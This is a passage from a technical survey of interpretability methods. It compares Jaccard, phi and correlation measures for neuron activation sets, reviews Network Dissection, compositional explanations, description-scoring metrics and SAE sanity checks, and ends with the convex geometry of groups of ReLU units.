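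The two obvious ways to compare a Jaccard score *J* with its chance baseline *J*₀ can rank pairs of units differently. Suppose each unit in a dense pair is on for 50% of inputs and the pair scores 0.5, while each unit in a sparse pair is on for 1% and the pair scores 0.1. Dividing *J* by *J*₀ gives 1.5 for the dense pair and about 20 for the sparse pair. The fraction of the distance from chance to a perfect score of 1, (*J* − *J*₀)/(1 − *J*₀), is 0.25 for the dense pair and 0.10 for the sparse pair. The ratio is suited to judging whether two units are related at all, and the fraction to judging how close they are to being duplicates.

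### Phi and the correlation of activations

The phi coefficient builds the chance correction into the measure. It is the ordinary correlation between two rows of ones and zeros. If $n_{11}$ inputs activate both units, $n_{10}$ only the first, $n_{01}$ only the second and $n_{00}$ neither, then

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11} n_{00} - n_{10} n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

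Phi is zero for independent units of any size, and negative if they overlap less than expected by chance. But its maximum is still below 1 when the sizes differ. In a sample of 10,000 pictures, the poodle unit and the dog unit would have a phi of only 0.30.

Phi also depends on inputs that activate neither unit. Adding 92 such inputs to the eight in the table raises phi for U1 and U2 from 0.26 to 0.56, while their Jaccard similarity stays at 0.40. The increase is reasonable, since sharing two inputs out of 100 is more surprising than sharing two out of eight. But it means two researchers can get different values of phi for the same pair of units if one uses a broader dataset.

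All the measures so far treat weak and strong activations alike. The correlation between activation values accounts for their strength and needs no threshold. The table below gives each measure for the three pairs, with containment in both directions. The shuffled column gives the average Jaccard similarity over all arrangements.

| | Jaccard | Ceiling | Shuffled | Containment | Phi | Correlation |
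|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U1 and U2** | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| **U1 and U3** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| **U2 and U3** | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.67, 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

U2 and U3 are the most similar pair by Jaccard similarity and by phi, yet their activations are almost uncorrelated. Both units are on for *c* and *d*, but U3 is strong on *c* and weak on *d*, while U2 is the reverse. This difference doesn't matter if we care only about which inputs switch the units on. But the next layer receives the activations, not just the on/off pattern, so the two units give it quite different inputs. Correlation can also mislead, because a few extreme values can determine it, and here U3's activation of 5.0 on *c* largely does.

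The choice of threshold can also reverse the ranking. With a cut-off at half of each unit's maximum, U2 and U3 share no inputs, so their score drops from 0.67 to 0. With the top-quarter threshold, U1 and U3 score 1. A quantile threshold has the advantage of making all sets the same size, so every pair has a maximum possible score of 1 and the same chance level.

### Estimating the score with MinHash

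Kutomanov considers a layer with 2,048 units and a sample of about two million inputs. Comparing every pair of units directly would take about eight trillion elementary operations, so the preprint uses a standard shortcut called MinHash.

MinHash puts all inputs in a random order and records, for each unit, the position of the first input in its activation set. The probability that two units have the same first input equals their Jaccard similarity, as Broder proved in 1997. For U1 and U2, only the five inputs in the union of their activation sets matter, and each is equally likely to come first. The recorded positions match only if that input is *c* or *d*, the two that activate both units, so the probability of a match is 2/5.

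Repeating this with *K* random orders gives each unit a list of *K* numbers, and the share of positions at which two lists agree estimates *J*. The standard error is $\sqrt{J(1-J)/K}$, or about 0.02 for *J* = 0.5 and *K* = 512. Kutomanov also proves that 738 orders are enough to rank two distances correctly with 95% confidence if the distances differ by 0.1, and 2,951 are enough if they differ by 0.05.

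The shortcut works best for dense units. At a true similarity of 0.005, a list of 512 numbers produces two or three matches on average, so it can't reliably distinguish 0.005 from 0.01. The shortcut also saves less work for sparse units. A unit that is on for 0.1% of two million inputs has an activation set of 2,000 inputs, which a computer can easily store and compare in full.

The figure of two million inputs also deserves some doubt. Kutomanov derives it from a bound that guarantees, with 99% confidence, that every unit's measured set size is within five percentage points of the true value. That bound holds for every possible half-space at once. But the 2,048 units are fixed before sampling, so Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee with about 2,600 inputs. Neither calculation guarantees an accurate Jaccard similarity, and an error of five percentage points is far too large for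 a unit that is on for 1% of inputs, so sparse units need a stricter target.

### Matching units between two networks

Kutomanov aims to compare layers in two separately trained networks. Unit 5 in one network has no particular relation to unit 5 in the other, because reordering a layer's units, along with their connections, does not change the network's function. Weights are not directly comparable either, because doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights does not change the network's output. This rescaling also leaves the unit's activation set at a threshold of zero unchanged, which is a good reason to compare activation sets instead of weights.

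The method computes the Jaccard distance between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other. It then uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair the units one to one so that the total distance is as small as possible. Repeatedly pairing the two closest remaining units can give a larger total. Suppose X1 is 0.1 from Y1 and 0.2 from Y2, while X2 is 0.2 from Y1 and 0.9 from Y2. Pairing X1 with Y1 first leaves X2 with Y2, for a total of 1.0, but the other pairing has a total of 0.4. The distance between the layers is the average distance over the pairs the algorithm finds.

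Kutomanov tested this on two small networks, each with two input values and 32 hidden ReLU units. Both learned to tell whether a point lies inside an ellipse, with about 99% accuracy. On 16,000 points spread evenly over a square, the preprint reports an average distance between the hidden layers of 0.156 with exact Jaccard distances and 0.170 with MinHash. But the distances it lists for the 32 pairs of units average 0.183 and 0.180, respectively. MinHash's error is small in either case, and the two methods chose the same partner for 28 of the 32 units.

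The distances also varied widely around the average. Half of the pairs had an exact distance below 0.1, so the two units in each of these pairs were on for almost the same points. Two pairs had a distance above 0.8.

Kutomanov interprets the result as relatively high similarity between the layers, but the experiment has no baseline. The algorithm picks the closest pairs, so it would report some similarity even between unrelated layers, and with only two input values there are few ways for units to differ. In a disc, two half-planes whose edges pass through the centre at an angle θ (in degrees) have a Jaccard distance of 2θ/(180 + θ). Two layers of 32 such units, each with evenly spread directions, could always be paired at an angle of at most 5.6°, which gives a distance of at most about 0.06, whatever the networks had learned. This calculation shows why the experiment needs a baseline, but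 it can't serve as one because the edges of trained units need not pass through the centre. Untrained networks that go through the same matching would provide one.

The single-author preprint lists several further limits. The method applies to fully connected ReLU layers and depends on a representative sample. If one layer has more units than the other, the unmatched units don't count. The method also keeps only one of any group of units with identical activation sets, so a layer with fifty copies of a unit looks the same as a layer with one.

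One-to-one matching can also miss similarity that exists only between groups of units. Suppose one network has units with activations *u* and *v*, and another has units with *u* + *v* and *u* + 2*v*. Both units in the second network are on whenever *u* or *v* is on, so their activation sets may not resemble either set in the first. Yet the next layer can compute the same weighted sums from either pair. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) therefore matches groups of units by their graded activations. Two groups match if weighted sums of each group can reproduce the activations of every unit in the other, within a chosen error. To find the largest match, the algorithm starts with all units in both layers, removes any that the remaining units in the other layer can't reproduce, and repeats this until there are no more to remove.

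Even by this more lenient standard, almost all convolutional layers had very low similarity between networks trained from different random starting weights. This conflicts with the close match in Kutomanov's experiment, although the networks are hardly comparable. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work that matched single units by correlation and found that networks share some core units but not the rarer ones.

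### Comparing inputs by their active units

Jaccard similarity can also compare two inputs instead of two units, using the columns of the table, which show the units each input activates. The score then measures how similarly the layer responds to the two inputs. Input *a* activates only U1 and *c* activates all three units, so they score 1/3. Inputs *c* and *d* activate the same units, so they score 1, although the strengths differ. Set size still affects the score, but it is now the number of units each input activates.

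Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, used this comparison to study grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. The networks had one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and Leon switched seven mechanisms borrowed from neuroscience on and off. In one task, the inputs came from four clusters, two for each class, and 5% of the training labels were wrong. Leon computed the average Jaccard similarity between the sets of active units for 8,192 pairs of inputs from the same cluster and for 8,192 pairs from different clusters. The difference between the two averages is the Jaccard gap. With all seven mechanisms on, the gap was about 0.22 and the network learned to classify new data perfectly. With all of them off, the gap was about 0.04 and accuracy on new data stayed near chance.

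Four of Leon's configurations show how much set size affects Jaccard similarity. The values in the chance column come from applying the formula for independent sets to the average share of active units. The adjusted gap is the raw gap divided by one minus chance.

| Mechanisms on | Connections kept | Active units | Same cluster | Different clusters | Gap | Chance | Adjusted gap | Perfect on new data |
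|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain modulation only | 100% | 82% | 0.864 | 0.825 | 0.039 | 0.69 | 0.13 | never |
| All but lateral inhibition and homeostasis | 35% | 75% | 0.901 | 0.835 | 0.066 | 0.60 | 0.17 | step 4,122 |
| All seven | 35% | 17% | 0.202 | 0.070 | 0.132 | 0.09 | 0.15 | step 3,081 |
| All but threshold modulation | 100% | 16% | 0.384 | 0.165 | 0.219 | 0.09 | 0.24 | step 2,503 |

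Raw same-cluster scores are misleading when networks differ in how many units they turn on. The failing network scores 0.864 and the best network in the table scores 0.384, but the failing network has most of its units on for every input, so even unrelated inputs would score about 0.69. The raw gap is a better measure, and it is 5.6 times larger in the best network than in the failing one. After adjustment, the ratio is about 1.9. The networks that succeed still separate the clusters better, but much of the difference in the raw gap comes from sparsity.

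The mechanisms directly cause part of that sparsity. Homeostasis, which had the most consistent benefit, raises the threshold of units that are on too often and lowers the threshold of units that are on too rarely. This changes the sizes of the activation sets, and therefore the Jaccard scores, even if the network learns nothing about the clusters.

In Leon's other task, the input is a list of 40 signs and the label is the product of the first three. The gap in Jaccard similarity between same-class and different-class pairs does not indicate how well a network has learned this rule. The fastest configuration classified new data perfectly by epoch 17, but its similarity was 0.943 for same-class pairs and 0.932 for different-class pairs, a gap of only 0.011. A slower configuration, which took until epoch 35, had a gap of 0.082.

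One likely reason is the choice of groups, since each class contains four different combinations of the three relevant signs. Two inputs from the same class with different combinations differ in two of these signs, while inputs from different classes may differ in just one. A network can therefore separate the classes without activating the same units for a whole class. The output also depends on how strongly the units are active, which Jaccard similarity doesn't measure.

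The chance formula fails for the fastest network. An input activates about 14% of the network's units on average, so the formula predicts a score of 0.07 for unrelated inputs. The actual scores are above 0.9 because 83% of the units are dead and most of the others are on for nearly every input. A valid baseline has to preserve the number of inputs that activate each unit, for example by shuffling each row of the table separately.

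### Sets with nothing in common

Jaccard similarity is zero for any two sets that share no member, however closely related their members are. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, found an example in a small hand-built network that sorts points on a plane into four quadrants. Bleher built a directed simplicial complex for each quadrant and compared these complexes, rather than activation sets, using a version of the Jaccard distance. Each complex is a collection of ordered groups of units. In each group, suppressing the earlier units together changes the activation of the last one.

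The Jaccard distance was the same for every pair of quadrants, because no two of the four complexes shared a group. But neighbouring quadrants are more alike than opposite ones. The cosine distance between the average activations, which depends on the angle between the two vectors, was smaller for neighbours.

The problem comes as much from what the complexes contain as from the measure. Four units in the network's first layer detect positive *x*, negative *x*, positive *y* and negative *y*. Each quadrant activates two of them. Neighbouring quadrants share one active unit and opposite quadrants share none, so Jaccard similarity on this layer's active units would be 1/3 for neighbours and 0 for opposites.

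The Jaccard distance was useful where the complexes did overlap. Bleher also built complexes from inputs that mixed two neighbouring quadrants. In the hand-built networks, each mixed complex was closer to the complexes of its own two quadrants than to those of the other two, by at least 0.16. In trained networks, this was true for three of the four mixtures.

Jaccard similarity also can't distinguish related from unrelated selective units when their activation sets don't overlap. A unit for French cooking terms and a unit for Italian ones might never be active on the same token, so their score would be 0, the same as for a French cooking unit and a computer code unit. Correlation doesn't help, because two ReLU units that are never active together have a slightly negative correlation whatever they respond to. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs other information, such as which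 other units are active on the inputs in each set.

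## How well do human descriptions match a unit's activation set?

A description such as "dog" defines a set of inputs, so researchers can measure how much that set overlaps with a unit's activation set. The overlap is usually small for a single label and somewhat larger for a combination of labels. The measured match also depends on the score used, because several common scores favour descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. A good match doesn't prove that the network learned anything, since networks with random weights can also produce features that are easy to describe.

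### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues designed Network Dissection for convolutional channels. The method needs images in which people have labelled what each part shows, so the team merged several existing datasets into one called Broden. Its 1,197 labels cover objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and most others to individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

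The method has four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and set the channel's threshold at the top 0.5% of its activations.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image, estimating the values between positions, and keep the pixels that reach the threshold.
3. Compute the IoU between these pixels and the pixels that have a given label, and repeat this for every label.
4. Give the channel the label with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

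The intersection and the union each include pixels from the whole dataset, except for images that have no label in the concept's category, so an image without any texture label doesn't count against a texture.

A cut-off of 0.04 is low. A channel and a label that cover the same number of pixels reach it when they share only about 8% of their pixels. The cut-off is still above the score expected by chance, since a channel that is on for 0.5% of pixels has an expected IoU of at most 0.005 with an unrelated label, however common the label is. A score above 0.04 is therefore fairly good evidence that the channel and the label are related, but not that the label describes the channel well. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many channels get a label but not how networks rank against each other.

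The fixed 0.5% also limits how well a common label can score. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so each colour covers about 9% of pixels on average. A channel that responds only to a colour this common would still have an IoU of at most about 0.055.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that most activated each channel in AlexNet, an early image network, and asked whether a label described most of them. They counted only channels that people had already found interpretable. Raters accepted 37% of the method's labels in the first convolutional layer and 71% in the fifth, compared with 82% and 91% of labels written by people. Part of the gap exists because Broden has too few labels for the simple patterns that early layers detect. For example, the method gave the label "crosswalk" to a channel that a person had described as "horizontal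 lines".

Another experiment tested whether individual channels match labels better than random directions in the same layer. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of them. They used a rotation, which loses no information, so the rest of the network could be adjusted to give the same outputs. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original channels did.

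This seems to conflict with the BERT study, in which annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. But both the networks and the tests were very different. The BERT annotators could name any pattern they saw in ten sentences, whereas Network Dissection requires a label from a fixed list to match the channel across the whole dataset.

### Combining labels

Many channels respond to something broader or narrower than any single label. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore combines labels with AND, OR and NOT into formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

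There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. They start with the labels that have the highest IoU, extend each with every other label, and keep the ten best results. They repeat this with those ten until the formulas reach a maximum length.

They applied this to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that recognises scenes. The average IoU was 0.059 with one label and 0.099 with up to ten. For one channel, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. That label was incomplete and misleading, because the ten-label formula, which had an IoU of 0.17, showed that the channel detects sports fields in general, though not football fields.

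Some of the improvement is automatic, because a search that allows longer formulas can still return a short one. Some of the extra labels may also fit chance patterns in the dataset, which is a good reason to score a formula on images that weren't used to find it.

Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 channels by hand. They judged that 69% detected a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic. A person still has to interpret the formula, because it can consist of unrelated words even when the channel detects one thing. For example, the channel described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" turned out to detect vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

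An uninformative formula can also have a high IoU. Mu and Andreas studied a second network, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and used zero as the threshold. One unit's formula had an IoU of 0.59, but they could not tell what the unit detects. The formula is true if the first sentence contains a noun and the second doesn't contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", which probably covers almost every pair of sentences in the dataset. If a description covers every input, its IoU equals the fraction of inputs that activate the unit, so the score may show little more than that the unit is on for about 59% of pairs.

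A top-0.5% threshold also leaves out all but the highest activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) cluster a unit's activations into several ranges and search for a formula for each.

### The best possible formula

Beam search can miss the best formula because it may discard a label that is useful only in combination with others. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, present the first practical algorithm guaranteed to find the best formula. The guarantee covers formulas up to a chosen length that are built by adding one new label at a time.

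They first rewrite the IoU as

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{I}{N + E}$$

where *N* is the number of pixels on which the channel is on, *I* is the number of these that the formula covers, and *E* is the number of other pixels that it covers. For each unfinished formula, the algorithm calculates the highest and lowest IoU that it could have after further labels are added. It drops the formula if its highest possible score is below a score that another formula is certain to reach.

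These limits are easy to calculate for pixels with a single label. Adding another label with OR keeps such a pixel, and adding one with AND removes it. Pixels with several labels cause the uncertainty, because the effect depends on which labels overlap. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the study used 25 labels that never overlap, and the algorithm took 0.08 seconds per channel. On Broden, where labels often overlap, it took about 96 minutes, roughly as long as the original beam search.

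On Broden, beam search and the optimal search chose different formulas for 9% of channels in a ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161. In some of these cases, the two formulas had the same IoU and differed only in how they connected the labels. Excluding those ties, beam search chose a formula with a lower IoU than the optimal one for about 7%, 23% and 28% of channels. These figures might be lower with Mu and Andreas's beam of ten, since La Rosa and Gilpin kept only five formulas at each step in their speed tests.

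IoU improved only slightly. Among the channels whose results differed, the average rose from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in the DenseNet. The search therefore can't be the main cause of the low scores in earlier work. Missing labels, the fixed threshold and channels that respond to things people have no word for are more likely causes.

But the choice between two formulas can matter even when their scores are equal. For one channel, beam search found "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal algorithm found "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The first formula suggests that the channel does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains no such image to test this.

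### Which score to use

IoU is only one way to score a description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 scores, including recall and precision. Recall is the share of the activation set that fits the description, and precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the unit.

In one of the paper's examples, a unit responds to pets. The sample consists of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is on for the dogs and the cat. The table below adds F1 and correlation to the three scores the paper reports.

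| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| **cat** | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| **pet** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **animal** | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | undefined |

"Animal" has perfect recall because it fits all three images that activate the unit. It also fits the three images that don't, but those don't affect recall, so "animal" and "pet" get the same score. Precision isn't affected by activating images that a description misses, so "dog" and "cat" both have perfect precision. Only "pet" has perfect IoU and F1. The correlation for "animal" is undefined in this sample because the description fits every image.

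This weakness affects a very common test, in which people see a unit's top inputs and judge whether a description fits them. The test, which Bau and colleagues used to check their labels, measures only recall. Ji and colleagues' test with generated drawings comes closer to measuring precision, but a description of just one of a polysemantic unit's concepts could easily pass it.

Oikarinen and colleagues turn the example into two checks. They start with the correct labels for a unit, then either remove half of them at random or add random ones until there are twice as many. Both changes make the description worse, so a reliable score should fall. To pass, a score must fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units in both checks. It must pass on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units. The table gives the results for real units.

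| Score | Falls with missing labels | Falls with extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| **Precision** | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| **Accuracy** | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| **AUC** | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| **IoU** | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| **F1** | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| **Correlation** | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| **Correlation, top-and-random** | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |

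Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the description and the unit agree. AUC is the probability that the description gives a higher score to a random input that activates the unit than to a random input that doesn't. Two other scores, cosine similarity and AUPRC, pass. AUPRC summarises how precision changes as recall increases.

Most failures come from units that are rarely on. Suppose a unit is on for 0.05% of inputs and the description fits it perfectly. If the description is then broadened to cover twice as many inputs, it is wrong on 0.05% of inputs, so accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. This matters most for SAE features, which are trained to be rarely on.

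The last row of the table shows that sampling can make an otherwise good score unreliable. In top-and-random sampling, half of the inputs come from the unit's highest activations and the rest are random. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. If a unit is on for 1% of inputs, doubling the number of inputs labelled as activating it mislabels about 1% of the inputs where it is off, and 25 random inputs will usually include none of these. Bricken and colleagues used this kind of sampling to score descriptions of their SAE features, so their scores may be too high for broad descriptions.

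Passing both checks is a minimum requirement, and some scores that pass are better than others. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each score picks out the correct description of units whose function is known, such as the output units of a classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation achieved 0.88, IoU and F1 0.81, precision 0.80 and recall 0.67. IoU was barely better than precision, even though precision fails the first check. Correlation probably does better because it uses activation strength and needs no threshold. Output units are an easy case, however, because they are trained to match human labels.

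### Per-unit interpretability at scale

Researchers can also test whether people understand a unit without asking them to describe it. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) builds on an experiment in which people see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it more. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

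Zimmermann and colleagues replace the person with a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating examples, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two new images, and *s*(*q*, *E*) the average similarity between an image and a set. The probability of a correct answer is then

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\,s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-) - s(q^-, E^+) + s(q^-, E^-)\,]\big)$$

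where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α is a constant chosen to match human results. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of *p* over 20 such tasks.

The automated score had a correlation of 0.80 with human scores for individual units, close to the estimated maximum of 0.82 given the noise in the human data. Zimmermann and colleagues also used it to choose the units it predicted would be easiest and hardest in two networks, and 236 new participants did best on the predicted easiest units and worst on the predicted hardest.

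The human study that supplied the original data, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), covered 767 units from nine models and found no practically relevant differences between the models. Zimmermann and colleagues used the automated score to test more than 70 million units from 835 models. The average score per model ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and better classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Within a model, the score fell over the first fifth of the layers, then rose steadily, and fell again near the end. Wider layers tended to score higher.

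Earlier results were mixed on whether networks are more accurate when their units are easy to describe. Bau and colleagues found that networks with more distinct object detectors did better on a new task. In Mu and Andreas's scene network, predictions were more accurate when units with a high IoU were active (r = 0.31), but in their sentence network, predictions were less accurate when such units were active (r = −0.60). The sentence network's most easily described units detected shallow cues, such as certain words that often occur in contradictions.

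Network Dissection counts how many labelled concepts a layer detects, whereas the Machine Interpretability Score measures whether a unit's top images look alike and differ from its bottom images. A unit that responds to a single colour can score very high on the second measure. This may explain the scores Zimmermann and colleagues found when they followed a ResNet-50 through training. The network scored above chance before training began, when many of its units appeared to depend on colour. Its score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features and later replaces them with more complex ones.

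### Features from random transformers

A high score can't by itself show that training produced the feature if an untrained network also scores above chance. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this with SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, made versions of each with random weights, and trained separate SAEs on the trained and random versions. Some random versions kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, while others had random embeddings too.

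A language model then wrote a description of each feature from examples that activate it. Given texts with some tokens marked, the model next used the description to predict whether those tokens activate the feature. Heap and colleagues measured the AUC of these predictions for 100 features per SAE.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Features from a control version, in which every occurrence of a token got a new random vector, scored close to chance. This shows that the test can detect features with no consistent meaning.

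A likely explanation is that a random network still preserves much of the information in its input. If the same token always enters as the same vector, an SAE can find a feature that responds to that token. "Fires on the word *river*" is then a correct description of the feature's activation set, although the network has learned nothing about rivers.

Heap and colleagues found that features of the random models were indeed concentrated on one or a few tokens. They measured this by the entropy

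$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *t*, calculated from its top examples. Entropy is zero if the feature responds to a single token and increases as its activation spreads over more tokens. It rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones. High entropy isn't enough to identify a learned feature, however, because the control version also had it. A feature has to respond to many different tokens and still be possible to describe.

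According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others replied that the results were valid but partly due to the procedure for writing and scoring descriptions. This is plausible because AUC fails Oikarinen and colleagues' check for extra labels, so the procedure may not penalise vague descriptions enough.

The problem does not seem to be universal. Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores did separate a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The Pythia results are consistent with this, since random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as size increased. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They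 argue that text is different because many of its concepts are rare and correspond closely to particular words, while useful chess concepts need not be rare. They claim only that average interpretability scores fail to show SAEs learning more from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing more.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but made parts of the SAE random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which uses the active features to rebuild the original activations. In one version, the encoder's weights stayed at their random starting values and only its thresholds could change, so training had little effect on which inputs activated a feature. In another, the decoder stayed random. In a third, the decoder could change, but each feature's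 direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The main tests used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues report an interpretability score of 0.87 for the partly random SAEs and 0.90 for fully trained ones. The scores were also close on two tests of usefulness, finding known concepts with a few features (0.69 and 0.72) and making targeted changes to the model's behavior (0.73 and 0.72).

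Because the differences are small, these scores are poor evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses. But the results don't show that training is unnecessary. The third version matched the trained SAEs most closely on interpretability, and a cosine similarity of 0.8 still lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. The other parts of each SAE could also adapt to the random part.

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover known feature directions from artificial data. They generated vectors with 100 values, each a sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200, and made some directions much more common than others. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth, a Top-K SAE, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. If real models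 behave similarly, SAEs miss many of their rarer features, even if every feature an SAE does contain is described accurately.

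## What do several units respond to together?

A single unit rarely matches a concept that people have a word for, but several units may match it together. The joint set of a group of units is the intersection of their activation sets, or the inputs that activate all of them. In the table with eight inputs, for example, the joint set of U1 and U2 is {c, d}. A joint set can be much more selective than the individual activation sets. Geometry limits which concepts a group can match exactly, and in trained networks the match is usually partial.

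### Intersections of half-spaces

A ReLU unit is active on a half-space of its layer's input space, so several units in that layer are active together only on an intersection of half-spaces. This intersection is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If two points lie on the same side of each flat boundary, so does everything between them. On a plane, the joint region of two units can be a strip or a wedge, and that of three units can be a triangle.

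A joint region sets conditions only for the units in the group. *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (Schmitt, 2026) specifies the state of every unit in the layer, for networks with a single ReLU layer. A layer with *l* units has at most 2^*l* on/off patterns, and each pattern that occurs belongs to one convex cell, or linear region. Within a cell, the network computes one linear function, whose weights are the sum of the active units' contributions. For example, if only units 1 and 3 are on, the weights equal those for the cell where only unit 1 is on plus those for the cell where only unit 3 is on.

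In a deeper network, the boundary of a later unit can bend, so the set of inputs that activate it need not be convex. While the earlier units keep the same on/off states, though, the later unit's input is a linear function of the network's input, so its boundary is flat. The set of inputs that share one on/off pattern across all layers is therefore still convex.

Zhang and colleagues treat groups of units as a level between a single unit and a full pattern. A single unit may respond to several unrelated concepts, while a full pattern can be too narrow because it specifies every unit. A layer with only 32 units has about 4.3 billion possible patterns, so most patterns would match no input in any realistic sample.

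Convexity can fail for Top-K SAEs, because a feature is on only if its score is among the *k* highest. Zhang and colleagues give an example with one input value *x*, three features with scores 1, *x* + 2 and 2 − *x*, and *k* = 2. The first feature is on at *x* = −2, where the scores are 1, 0 and 4, and at *x* = 2, where they are 1, 4 and 0. But it is off at *x* = 0, where they are 1, 2 and 2.

### Which concepts a group can match

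Zhang and colleagues worked out when ReLU units can separate a concept from everything else in the data. Separation means that every input in the concept activates all units in the group, and every other input leaves at least one of them off. Let *C* be the inputs in the concept and *D* all the others. The convex hull of a set, written Conv, is the smallest convex set that contains it. On a plane, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. A single unit can separate the concept if and only if

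$$\text{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\text{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing$$

and a finite group of units can do so if and only if

$$\text{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing$$

The bar adds the limit points of a set, which makes no difference for a finite sample.

Suppose a layer has a single input value. The concept has inputs at 4 and 5, and the other inputs are at 1, 2 and 8. The hull of the other inputs runs from 1 to 8 and includes the concept, so no single unit can separate it. But no other input lies between 4 and 5, so a unit that is on above 3 and a unit that is on below 6 can separate it together. If the concept's inputs were at 2 and 8 and another input were at 5, no group of units of any size could separate it.

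This is because a joint region is convex, so if it contains the concept, it also contains the concept's hull and any other inputs inside that hull. Each input outside the hull can be separated from it by a flat boundary. In a finite sample, one unit per unwanted input outside the hull is therefore always enough to exclude them all, and one boundary can exclude many inputs.

The condition can be hard to meet when one concept lies inside another. For example, poodles can be separated from other dogs only if no other dog lies in the poodles' hull. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding more, narrower features to an SAE can't resolve every mixture.

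On a small sample, however, nearly every concept meets the condition. In a space with *n* dimensions, a flat boundary can divide *n* + 1 points in any way, unless the points all lie on a single flat boundary. With 768 dimensions and a few hundred inputs, even a single unit can separate almost any set that a researcher could name. The theorems also assume that the weights can take any values, so they show that suitable units could exist, not that training produces them.

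A stricter goal is to match the concept everywhere in the space, including places with no data. A group can come arbitrarily close to this if and only if the concept is convex, apart from differences of zero probability, but it may need very many units. For a smooth convex shape in *r* dimensions, Zhang and colleagues prove that *m* units can keep the error below a bound proportional to $m^{-2/(r-1)}$. Halving this bound takes twice as many units in three dimensions and 256 times as many in 17 dimensions.

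The number of units also limits how many concepts a layer can separate, because each concept needs its own group. A layer of 1,000 units has 500,500 groups of one or two units, but different groups can have the same joint set. For example, the three units in the eight-input table form seven groups with only three different joint sets: {a, b, c, d}, {c, d, e} and {c, d}.

### Formal concept analysis

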